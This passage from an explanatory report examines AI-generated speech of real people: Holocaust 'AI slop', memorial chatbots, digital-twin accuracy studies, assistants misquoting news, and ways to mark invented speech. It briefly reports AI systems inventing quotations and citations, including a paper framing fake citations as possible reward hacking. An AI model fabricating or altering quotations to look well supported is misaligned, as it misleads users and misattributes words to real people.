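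Labels are often missing even from the original post. *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, by KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme, the memorial at a former concentration camp in Hamburg, analyses 100 Facebook posts of AI-generated camp scenes from June to August 2026. Of these, 56% had no label from either the platform or the account. Facebook's owner, Meta, had labelled 52% of the still images but only 16% of the videos, although about a quarter of the videos carried a watermark. In roughly a fifth of all posts, users pointed out the AI in prominent comments. Those comments help people who read them, but they are lost when somebody downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere.

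The memorial's staff found the posts through searches and Facebook's suggestions, and tried not to take too many from one account, so the percentages may not hold for the whole platform. The posts also show invented scenes in general, not only real people speaking. The low figure for videos is still discouraging, because a recreation of someone talking is a video. None of the posts went viral, and the typical one got 115 likes. The staff worry more about the number of posts, which grows by the hour.

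Their count followed an open letter that German memorial sites published on 13 January 2026. More than 30 memorials, foundations and initiatives were behind the letter, according to FAZ's *KI-Fakes zum Holocaust* (2026). As an example of the problem, KZ-Gedenkstätte Dachau's *Open letter* (2026) cites a Facebook post called "The Blanket of Strangers", which shows a scene in Dachau that an AI system made up.

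In the full text, which the Arolsen Archives also published, the signatories blame two groups. Content farms use the emotional pull of the Holocaust to earn advertising money, and others want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. They ask platforms to do five things:

- work with memorials and archives to detect false material
- act against it without waiting for users' reports
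- let users report distorted history as misinformation
- stop the accounts that spread it from earning money
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing

The signatories also say that users increasingly doubt authentic documents. They offer no measurements, but the listening tests that showed growing distrust of real recordings make the claim plausible. If the signatories are right, even honest fiction does harm, because each convincing recreation gives viewers another reason to suspect the real footage.

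In their letter, the memorials accept that AI can be useful in teaching, and they do not reject invented speech as such. The labels they demand would help anyone who makes honest dramatisations.

### Reaching people who don't visit archives

Defenders reply that the archives' caution leaves many people with nothing. Schnabel (2025) writes in *TikTok, KI, Computerspiele* that TikTok, Instagram and video games increasingly shape how young people picture history, and that AI-animated historical figures already tell their own life stories there. Interest is high, but the quality is mixed. According to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Is AI Writing History?*, the foundation's Johannes Rudloff argued at a June 2026 conference that AI can overcome barriers to access.

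People also distort history on these platforms without AI. Vielfalt-Mediathek's *Holocaust als Meme* (2025) describes a TikTok video in which a friendly-looking young man asks, "What about the German victims?" and adds false information about what the Allies did. A teenager who sees the video may never watch a two-hour testimony, but a short dramatisation might at least reach them.

The World Jewish Congress tried this in June 2025 with a 23-second AI clip of Anne Frank smiling and starting to write at a desk. Axelrod reports in *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* that the clip drew nearly 800 comments, including one from a survivor's daughter who found it "so incredible that they can animate these photos". She clearly knew she was watching an animation. But a child who sees the clip first could easily mistake it for a second real film of Anne, when only one is known to exist.

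Comments measure attention, and the film experiments suggest that attentive viewers remember a film's errors as well as its facts. The argument from reach is also strongest on the platforms where clips lose their context fastest. Makers who want that audience should therefore choose forms that still look invented after someone has cut them up. They could use an actor viewers recognise, an animated drawing, or a narrator who says "she might have answered" in the same sentence as the answer. The Congress could have drawn Anne at her desk. The clip would have been less astonishing and might have received fewer comments, but no child would have mistaken it for film of her.

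## Can a model say what the person would have said?

A narrator who says "she might have answered" is guessing about a real person. Researchers have measured how good such guesses are, mostly by simulating living people, who can supply the right answers. The results depend heavily on the kind of likeness tested.

### Three kinds of fidelity

A chatbot of Maya's grandmother could be faithful in three ways. It could sound like her, calling Maya "pet". It could match her known opinions, such as her disapproval of her sister's divorce in 1974. Or it could predict her answer to a question she never faced, such as what she would think of Maya's parents splitting up.

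Style is the easiest to copy because almost every message contains evidence of it. An opinion may appear only once in the archive, and the archive contains no answer to a new question. A model could state the grandmother's view of the 1974 divorce correctly but in bureaucratic prose unlike hers. It could also reproduce every view she recorded and still wrongly predict her view of Maya's parents, because people often judge a daughter differently from a sister.

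In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) also distinguishes resemblance to a particular person from resemblance to people in general. An invented character can seem perfectly human without resembling any particular person. A listener who never met the grandmother can judge only whether the chatbot sounds human.

### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes the best-known early test. Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and a colleague fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then put the same questions to the model and collected four answers to each without picking the best ones. The 425 participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work among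 them were right 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%.

The experts chose a machine answer almost half the time, but they saw four machine answers alongside Dennett's. On average, they picked each machine answer about 12% of the time, so they were roughly four times as likely to pick Dennett's answer as any particular imitation. A chatbot's user is in a weaker position than the experts because she sees only one reply and has no genuine answer to compare it with.

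GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model would probably fool more experts, but that wouldn't show that Dennett agreed with its answers. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser said one attraction of choosing Dennett over Kant was that the researchers could ask him. Dennett said that he would happily sign a few of the best machine answers but that others got his views wrong. He died in 2024, so nobody can ask him about a newer model's answers.

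### Friends, strangers and later interviews

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who knew the person with judges who didn't. A volunteer provided about ten years of private conversations, more than 72,000 messages, and answered 60 prompts, half of them small talk and half about opinions. Several versions of a model answered the same prompts. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one version's answers to the volunteer's own. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real answers most often.

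Fine-tuning helped more with small talk, and retrieving old messages helped more with opinions. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, while the retrieval version named action and fantasy. Both answers are believable, and a stranger couldn't choose between them. The study covers one volunteer and a small model, and a better model might well do better with the friends.

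*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with interviews of public figures. It gave models material from the oldest 80% of each person's interviews and asked them questions from the newest 20%. A memorial chatbot has a similar task, since it also has to answer later questions from an older record. The main comparison covered 100 people and 30,355 questions, and three other language models judged the answers.

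Given only the person's name, the model contradicted facts from the later interviews in 7% to 20% of its answers, depending on the judge. With 1,000 earlier questions and answers in the prompt, the range fell to between 6% and 12%. But an answer can avoid contradicting the facts without resembling what the person really said. On a five-point similarity scale, where 3 means moderate overlap, even the best methods averaged between 2.6 and 3.5.

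Contradictions were rarest, below 3.5%, for questions about motives and values, like Maya's. But that may only show that it is hard to contradict bland statements about values, such as "Sometimes two good people are happier apart," which fit almost any life.

Li and colleagues also found that a model can get better at imitating a person's style while getting more facts wrong. They fine-tuned a small model separately on each person's interviews and compared it with the same model given 100 examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned versions matched people's personalities slightly better (77.8% against 74.8%) but contradicted the facts more often (16.6% against 13.8%). A family that chose the chatbot that sounded most like their grandmother could therefore end up with the less accurate one.

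### A thousand interviews

The most encouraging results come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours on their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each full transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The model and the person then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the person answered them again two weeks later.

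People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues report normalised accuracy, which is the model's rate of agreement with a person divided by that person's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers. The model matched participants on 68.85% of questions, or about 122 of the 177. Participants matched themselves on 81.25%, or about 144. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

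The model was wrong on almost a third of the questions, although that figure is easily misread as 85% correct. Dividing the model's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, since no model can be expected to match people more reliably than they match themselves, but it can make weak predictions look strong. If someone repeated only half of their answers and a model matched 45% of that person's answers, the normalised accuracy would be 0.90, even though the model was wrong 55% of the time.

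A model that had only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology also scored well, reaching 0.71. The two-hour interview therefore closed about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency, which shows that a model can learn something about an individual.

In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model. With the interviews alone, it matched 69.4% of answers, hardly more than before. Adding the participants' answers to other survey questions raised this by about three percentage points. The main limit is probably what people told the interviewer. The transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on what similar people tend to think.

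Extra information about a person did not improve predictions in five economic games, in which participants decided how to share or risk money. None of the prompted simulations predicted individual choices better than the group's average did. What people say about themselves may not reliably predict what they do when they have to give something up. In her 1974 letter, the grandmother similarly disapproved of her sister's divorce but offered her a bed anyway.

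### Digital twins and demographic guesses

Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines one as a model that is built from one person's real responses and must answer new questions as that person would. It calls every twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

A twin should at least predict a person's answers better than a simpler method does. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses as its main baseline a demographic lookup, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with similar demographics. If a twin of Maya's grandmother predicts her answers no better than the typical answer for churchgoing women her age does, her 200 recordings haven't improved the prediction.

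Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared 1,784 of those people with their twins in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers on each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

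| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the demographic facts did. They did improve the correlation, so the twins reflected differences between people better, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

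Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A guess based on demographics gives both a 3. Their digital twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people who had higher incomes, had more education and attended religious services moderately often. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem.

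Two papers from November 2026 support the same conclusion. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a further analysis of digital twins from the same project, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's answers added. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, and found that a low average error often came from guessing near the population average. Most people are fairly close to average, so such guesses are accurate for them but not for unusual people.

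Park and colleagues later got better results. Their simulations built from both interviews and surveys were no longer closer to a generic simulation than to the real person, agreeing with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The spread of their answers was also 87% of the human spread, up from 70% with demographics alone. Flattening therefore comes partly from giving the model too little information about the person. Using a newer model does not fix it by itself, since with demographics alone the older GPT-4o flattened people less than Opus 5.5 did. However, Park and colleagues asked mostly standard survey questions, whereas Peng and colleagues included many new situations, which are closer to Maya's question.

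Groups are easier to predict than individuals. A 2026 study in *Nature* found that models can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well, according to Steve Bickley of QUT, an Australian university. But a model may predict well how grandmothers in general react to a divorce and still be wrong about a particular grandmother.

### What nobody can check for the dead

All of these tests need a right answer. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues that researchers should check a simulation against real answers that the same person gave but the model has not seen. Maya's grandmother never gave an answer about this divorce and can't give one now, so there is nothing to check the model's answer against.

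Her family could partly test this by withholding 40 of the 200 recordings from the chatbot, having it answer the questions from those recordings, and comparing its replies with what she said. A chatbot that failed should not answer harder questions. The family would learn less from a pass, because the withheld answers come from the same period as the rest and cover subjects an interviewer thought to raise, while Maya wants to ask about what the archive left out.

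Defenders of prediction can also use a model's error rate on living people to estimate its error rate on the dead, just as doctors estimate a patient's chances from other patients' outcomes without knowing how she will do. This is a good reply to the claim that predictions about the dead are meaningless. But the error rate comes mainly from multiple-choice surveys of living volunteers, and it would be rash to apply it to an open-ended conversation with a simulation of someone who died years ago.

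People also change their minds. Park and colleagues' participants gave a different answer to almost one question in five when asked again two weeks later. In Guo and colleagues' study, adding messages more than about eight years old slightly worsened the imitation, perhaps because the volunteer had changed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that people's starting views strongly predicted their later ones. Models that had to guess both the starting and later views did not faithfully reproduce how people changed their minds. The only starting view Maya has on someone else's divorce dates from 1974.

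There may not even be a single correct answer. The grandmother might have said one thing to her daughter in tears and another to her son-in-law. Brunet suggests that a clone should match the whole range of a person's possible responses. By that standard, an excellent chatbot could be stern with Maya on Monday and regretful on Tuesday, and neither reply would be the one her grandmother would have given.

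In practice, the family judges whether a chatbot's reply is what the person would have said. Manning and colleagues found that mourners tend to put emotional fit before factual accuracy. *Remember You* (2026) describes users who corrected a chatbot of a dead relative when its replies didn't match their expectations. Over time, the relative's faults tended to fade from the replies and the good qualities grew stronger. If Maya tells the chatbot that Grandma would never have been so harsh, its next reply will fit Maya's memory better, but it will give her no new evidence about her grandmother.

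### How accurate is accurate enough?

No level of accuracy would justify writing "Grandma said" before generated words, because the phrase means that she actually said them. Similarly, someone who can predict a friend's vote every time still can't cast it for her.

"Grandma would probably have said" is a claim about likelihood, so accuracy matters, but a sentence usually makes several claims. Suppose a reply expresses sympathy, approves of the divorce and advises Maya not to take sides. If the model has a 69% chance of being right about each, and the three are independent, it has about a 33% chance of being right about all three (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69). Even a model that matched people as well as they match themselves, at 81%, would get all three right only 53% of the time. Real opinions are often linked, which would change these numbers, and the calculation doesn't cover whether the exact wording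 is right.

A short, general prediction is much easier to defend than a speech. Before offering a prediction, a service should show that its model predicts the person's withheld answers to similar questions better than a guess based on demographics. It should also say how likely the prediction is to be right and let the family see the evidence. A prediction that is only more likely than not to be right may be enough for a conversation at home, but it would be far too weak for a dispute over a will or for a sentence that a court or newspaper will treat as the person's view.

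The simplest way to check what a living person would say is to ask them. The busy professional whose software answers her email can approve a draft, however the software produced it. Maya's service can't ask the woman whose views it is estimating, because she has died, so it should give the estimate in its own voice: "She may have disapproved of this divorce too, but she left nothing about it."

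## Do AI systems quote people accurately?

Language models often misquote people, sometimes even when the source text is in their input. Quoting someone should be easier than predicting what she would have said. If Maya asks what her grandmother thought of her sister's divorce, the answer is in the 1974 letter, and the service only has to reproduce it.

### How a model invents a quotation

A language model writes quotations as it writes everything else, by predicting likely next words. An opening quotation mark makes words that sound like speech more likely, but it doesn't make the model look anything up. If a user types "Ask not what your country", the model will almost certainly finish President Kennedy's line correctly, because the line appeared so often in its training data. When a user asks for a remark by a little-known official, the most likely words are the kind of thing such officials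 tend to say.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives two explanations for invented references, and both could apply to invented quotations. The first is that the model doesn't know the real reference, so it produces the most plausible substitute. The second is that training encourages invention, because developers reward answers that look well supported, and a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

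To test whether models invent references out of ignorance or because training rewards it, the paper uses references that are real but obscure. A model that invents references only out of ignorance should do so about as often for these as for questions that no real reference answers, since it can't supply a real one in either case. The difference matters because better search would fix ignorance, whereas fixing a bad reward requires developers to check references before rewarding them.

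Copyright can also make quotations less accurate. Developers limit how much protected text their models reproduce, partly because authors and publishers have sued them. These limits can lead a model to paraphrase, which is harmless unless the model keeps the quotation marks and so presents the paraphrase as someone's exact words. The risk is greater for a paragraph from a published memoir than for a single line.

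### Copying with the source in view

If the letter is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to reproduce it from memory. But it still generates the copy a word or so at a time, and it can make an error at any point.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings. A single wrong character counted as failure. Three small models succeeded 52% of the time on average, but their success rate was 62% on the articles and 14% on the contracts. The contract task also required the model to find the right clauses and put them in a set format, so some of those failures weren't copying errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, scored only 56% on the contracts.

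Some models replaced a word in the middle of a passage with another plausible one. Others continued past the end or stopped early at a full stop. Zhang and colleagues traced these errors to the scores that a model gives each possible next word. They subtracted the score of the highest-scoring other word from the score of the word in the source. The difference was usually large, and errors clustered where it was close to zero.

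In an invented example, a model is copying the grandmother's sentence "I can't say I think it is right." After "it", the model scores "is" at 7.9 and "was" at 8.1, so it writes "was", and she now seems to disapprove of something already over. Software that adjusted the scores when they were this close raised the three models' average from 52% to 70%. Fine-tuning the models on the copying tasks raised it to 91%, and the two methods together raised it to 95%.

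A model can also put the user's words into a quotation. *RA-MTR* (2025) describes a test in which models had to pick a quotation to suit a passage about a dying rose. The source was a George Herbert poem containing the words "Sweet dews shall weep thy fall". Llama 3 returned "Sweet dewdrops fall from the sky", a phrase from the passage, not the poem. A memorial chatbot that made the same mistake would attribute Maya's words to her grandmother.

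*TimeStampEval* (2025) tested searches for quotations in speech transcripts. GPT-5 sometimes joined text from separate places, producing passages that the speaker never said as a whole, even though every word was genuine.

### What the broadcasters found

In November 2024, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT's search tool 200 genuine quotations from news articles and asked where each came from. Its answers were partly or wholly wrong for 153 of them. The test measured whether the tool could trace quotations, not whether it invented any.

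BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in December 2024, and checked the quotations from BBC articles. According to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, 13% of these quotations were altered or missing from the article the assistant cited.

The BBC then ran a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to free versions of the four assistants for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 that contained direct quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often.

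| Speaker | Words in the source | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon Graham, trade union leader | "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" |
| Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister | "It's a very stupid thing to do" | "stupid trade war" |
| European Parliament, on Türkiye | Membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" | Membership criteria "remain unmet" |
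| Yulia Svyrydenko, Ukrainian minister | "balanced and fair" | The same words, attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky |

Some quotations had no original. Gemini reported that people describe Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the phrase doesn't appear in the source it cited.

The 13% and 12% figures don't show whether quoting had improved, because the BBC counted quotations while the EBU study counted answers, and one answer can contain several quotations. The assistants did refuse a smaller share of questions than before, only 17 of 3,113. The report links their overconfidence to an argument by OpenAI researchers that training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

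These results are also getting old. Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT on GPT-4o, and developers have since released several generations of better models. Yet *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the October 2025 study when it reported the EBU's July 2026 call for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of their news. Newer assistants probably quote more accurately, but measuring the improvement would require a new count.

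### Twenty-six quotations in a book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality, came out in May 2026. A week later, the New York Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. The Miami Herald's reprint of that report, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, says the Times found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful". In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) writes that 26 quotations had failed scrutiny by October.

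One of them has the technology journalist Kara Swisher writing, "The most sophisticated A.I. language model is like a mirror." Swisher told the Times that she "never said that" (FlowingData, 2026). The line is on her subject and sounds like something a columnist might write, so an editor had no obvious reason to doubt it. The book also misquoted Lisa Feldman Barrett, a professor at Northeastern University. In her own account of the affair, Barrett mentions that Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

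The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum writes that dead links and false reference numbers were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly survived. He also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, the quotations needed to be checked after the last AI edit, because software could have changed them after any earlier check.

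Rosenbaum accepts responsibility and has corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition. But the first edition is still in circulation, and its false quotations can enter the data that later models learn from. In his article about the affair, he also printed ChatGPT's answer to a question about OpenAI's position on truth, attributing it to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT did produce those words, but a generated answer doesn't establish the company's position.

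News outlets have made similar mistakes. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of errors for the trade magazine Press Gazette, that the New York Times presented an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed AI-generated words to Scott Shambaugh, a software developer whose real words were on his public blog.

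### Turning interviews into life stories

Memoir services rewrite people's words on purpose. A customer talks into a phone, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into prose for a family book. Remento, one such service, prints a code beside each story so readers can play the original recording.

A customer can make a ghostwritten chapter her own by approving it, as a politician does with a speech. But someone with 200 short chapters to approve may skim them. The rewrite may also outlast the recording. If Maya's family later builds a chatbot from the book, the chatbot could quote the model's prose as her grandmother's exact words.

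In this invented example, the grandmother talks about her first job. Bold type marks every word that she did not say.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Spoken | "I was, um, fifteen when I went to the biscuit factory. Well, I didn't like it. I didn't, I didn't hate it either. The noise, you know, it got in your head. And Mum took my wages, most of them, so. But I had Friday nights, I did have Friday nights." |
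| Lightly edited transcript | "I was fifteen when I went to the biscuit factory. I didn't like it. I didn't hate it either. The noise, it got in your head. And Mum took my wages, most of them. But I had Friday nights." |
| First-person rewrite | "**At** fifteen I **started work at** the biscuit factory. I **hated** the noise, **which followed me home every night**, and I **resented handing** most of my wages to Mum. But Friday nights **were mine**, and **they taught me** the **value** of **independence**." |

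The edited transcript adds nothing, but it omits the "so" where she trailed off after mentioning the wages, which may have been the only sign that she minded. In the rewrite, 20 of the 42 words are new. It has her hating the noise, resenting her mother and drawing a moral from her Friday nights, none of which is in the recording.

Marking new words doesn't catch every change in meaning. A rewrite could use only words from the recording and still include the sentence "I did hate it" when the speaker said the opposite. A careful service would put only the transcript in quotation marks and label the rewrite as a story based on it.

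### When altered wording changes the meaning

American courts have had to decide how far a writer may alter a quotation. In 1983 the New Yorker published Janet Malcolm's profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, with long passages attributed to him in quotation marks. Masson sued for libel, alleging that he had never said some of it.

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a deliberate change to a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it makes a "material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement", since interviewers routinely tidy up what people say. The Court also rejected a looser test that would have protected any rational interpretation of the speaker's words. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own, so a writer can't defend an altered quotation as an interpretation.

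One disputed passage concerned why Masson had changed his middle name. The article quoted him as saying that it "sounded better", but on tape he said he "just liked" it. The Court found no material difference.

Another passage showed that a cut alone can change the meaning. Kurt Eissler, who ran the Freud Archives, had asked Masson to keep quiet about being dismissed. In the article, Eissler calls silence the honourable thing to do, and Masson comments that Eissler "had the wrong man". The article leaves out Eissler's hint, on the tape, that silence might get Masson his job back. The cut makes Masson seem to scorn honour, when he may have been turning down a deal. The Court let a jury decide whether this and four other passages were libellous, and in 1994 a jury found for Malcolm.

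Graham's "drastic pay reductions" would probably pass the Court's test because it keeps the substance of "savage pay cuts", though it loses the anger. The line about Türkiye would probably fail. A speaker who says that criteria "are not up for negotiation" is refusing to bargain, while one who says that they "remain unmet" is judging Türkiye's record. The grandmother's "I resented" also fails, because nothing in the recording establishes that she felt resentment.

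Courts use the Masson test to decide when a writer may be liable, but it is too lenient for an archive or a chatbot. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) calls for quotations to have the exact words in the same order and name the right speaker. That is reasonable for software. Malcolm worked partly from notes, but a computer that holds the source can copy it perfectly, as long as the language model doesn't retype it.

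### Systems that can only copy

Designers can prevent retyping errors by limiting what the model can write. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed with aircraft maintenance in mind, where technicians need a manual's exact wording. The model opens a bracket to start a quotation, and the software then blocks every word that would not continue a passage in the source. Once the model has copied "But there is a" from the grandmother's letter, it can only write "bed" or close the bracket.

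Between 37% and 96% of the quotations matched the source exactly without the restriction, depending on the model and the task, and 98% to 100% matched with it. The few failures seem to have happened when the model joined the bracket to the next letter, so the restriction never switched on.

The restriction guarantees exact wording, but a quotation can still misrepresent what the speaker meant. For example, the software would allow "I think it is right" as a quotation from "I can't say I think it is right", because the words appear there in an unbroken run. The restriction also didn't make the models much better at choosing what to quote. Quotations chosen by Qwen3, one of the three models, matched the reference answer about a third of the time with or without the restriction.

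Copying whole sentences would prevent the worst cuts to quotations. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes a common way to do this, in which software numbers the sentences and the model returns only the numbers of those it selects.

Extraction also works for research papers. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tests systems that answer questions by returning passages from the papers instead of writing a reply. Its test contains 100 pairs of questions and retrieved text. In 53 of them, the text contained nothing relevant, so the right response was to return no passage.

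Training can make models quote exactly more often when they have no source in front of them. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) used software that checks whether text appears in a trusted collection. They trained models to prefer answers containing more text from that collection, which increased verbatim quoting by up to 130%. This doesn't guarantee that any particular quotation is real, and finding a sentence in the collection doesn't establish who said it.

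### Checking a quotation

A service that quotes real people could follow five steps:

1. Retrieve the original letter, recording or article, not another page that quotes it.
2. Have software copy whole sentences from it.
3. Compare the finished quotation with the source, character by character.
4. Show the speaker, the date and what the person was talking about.
5. If any of this is impossible, paraphrase without quotation marks.

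The comparison should ignore only trivial differences, such as line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses a much looser check, which labels a quotation "exact" if it is at least 80% similar to a source passage. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts.

A model might drop two characters from the grandmother's sentence and write "I can say I think it is right". Without the full stop, her version has 31 characters and the model's has 29, all of which match hers. The similarity is (2 × 29) / (31 + 29), or about 97%, so the check would label the quotation exact although it reverses her meaning. The check can also reject a perfect quotation. If her 31 characters came from a passage of 310, the similarity would be (2 × 31) / (31 + 310), or about 18%, and the check would label them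 "inaccurate".

Approximate matching is still useful for finding a passage. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, the model copies the text as closely as it can, and software looks for the closest match in the source. A service can then discard the model's copy and print the original.

A transcript of a recording may itself contain errors. Speech recognition can get a word wrong, and transcribers often leave out hesitations or write "cannot" for "can't". Someone should also listen to the audio before the service prints an important sentence.

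Comparing the text character by character wouldn't have caught the mistake about Svyrydenko, whose exact words appeared under Zelensky's name. Showing the speaker and context lets readers catch such errors. For Maya, the service might display the lines from the letter with a note that her grandmother wrote them to her sister in 1974, when the sister was leaving Frank. If the letter had been lost and only the sister remembered it, the service could write that, according to the sister, Maya's grandmother disapproved but offered them somewhere to stay.

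## How an AI can signal invented speech

A memorial chatbot can quote a line from a grandmother's letter exactly and then add a sentence the model made up. Unless something marks the change, the user will probably take both as the grandmother's words. Designers can mark it in at least six ways. These methods differ most in how much someone can learn from the marking if they join halfway through or see only an excerpt.

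### Six signals

| Signal | A user who arrives halfway | Someone who sees only an excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | Misses it, unless it stays on screen | Misses it |
| A label on each utterance | Learns which of the remaining lines are invented | Sees it in a full screenshot, but not in copied text or audio |
| Third-person framing ("She might have said") | Learns that someone else is speaking about her | Still sees it, because it is part of the sentence |
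| A different voice for invented passages | Hears two voices but may not know why | Notices only if they know her real voice |
| A link to the source clip | Can check any line that has one | Usually loses the link |
| "No record of her view survives" | Learns that the archive has no answer to this question | Still sees it, because it is the whole answer |

A notice at the start is the easiest signal to add, but it is also the easiest to miss, so the guidelines for documentaries advise against relying on it alone. In a chatbot that mixes quotation with invention, the notice also doesn't distinguish between the two, so Maya can know that she is talking to software and still not know which lines her grandmother wrote.

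A service can signal invented speech by labelling individual sentences, not just whole replies. It should label genuine quotations too, because if only the invented sentences carry labels, an invented sentence whose label fails to appear will look genuine.

Third-person framing is the hardest signal to lose when text is copied. If someone pastes "She might have disapproved" into a family group chat, it still reads as a guess. But the wording doesn't show what the guess is based on, and some of the mourners Manning and colleagues studied still called a third-person narrator "grandma".

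A second voice suits people listening without a screen. The service could read letters in the grandmother's cloned voice and everything else in a narrator's, but it would have to explain this first. A link to the source lets Maya check a quotation for herself, but the only sign of an invented line would be a missing link, which people easily overlook.

"No record of her view survives" is very clear but slightly too strong, because it is based only on a search that found nothing. The search may have missed a passage, or a cousin may have a letter that nobody has scanned. "I found nothing about this in her letters or recordings" is more accurate.

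A careful service would combine several of these signals. The wording should make clear that the speech is invented, because wording survives copying, while labels and links supply the detail.

### Viewers who knew the video was fake

People need a signal that speech is invented. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers who saw a deepfake without a warning were no more likely to notice something odd than viewers who saw only authentic videos (32.9% against 34.1%).

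Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a prominent warning is enough. In the first of three experiments, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official, John Carter. One group then watched a 60-second deepfake in which he seemed to admit, on hidden camera in a bar, that he had taken a bribe. Just before watching, they read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

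Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group -0.40, even though the warned group had been told that the confession was fake. The averages were almost one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.96), where the standard deviation is the typical spread of individual ratings.

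The second experiment, with 275 people, added real videos and included some viewers who got no warning and others who got a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. The table shows the share of each group that judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What people saw | Bribery video (experiment 2) | Burger video (experiment 3) |
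|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
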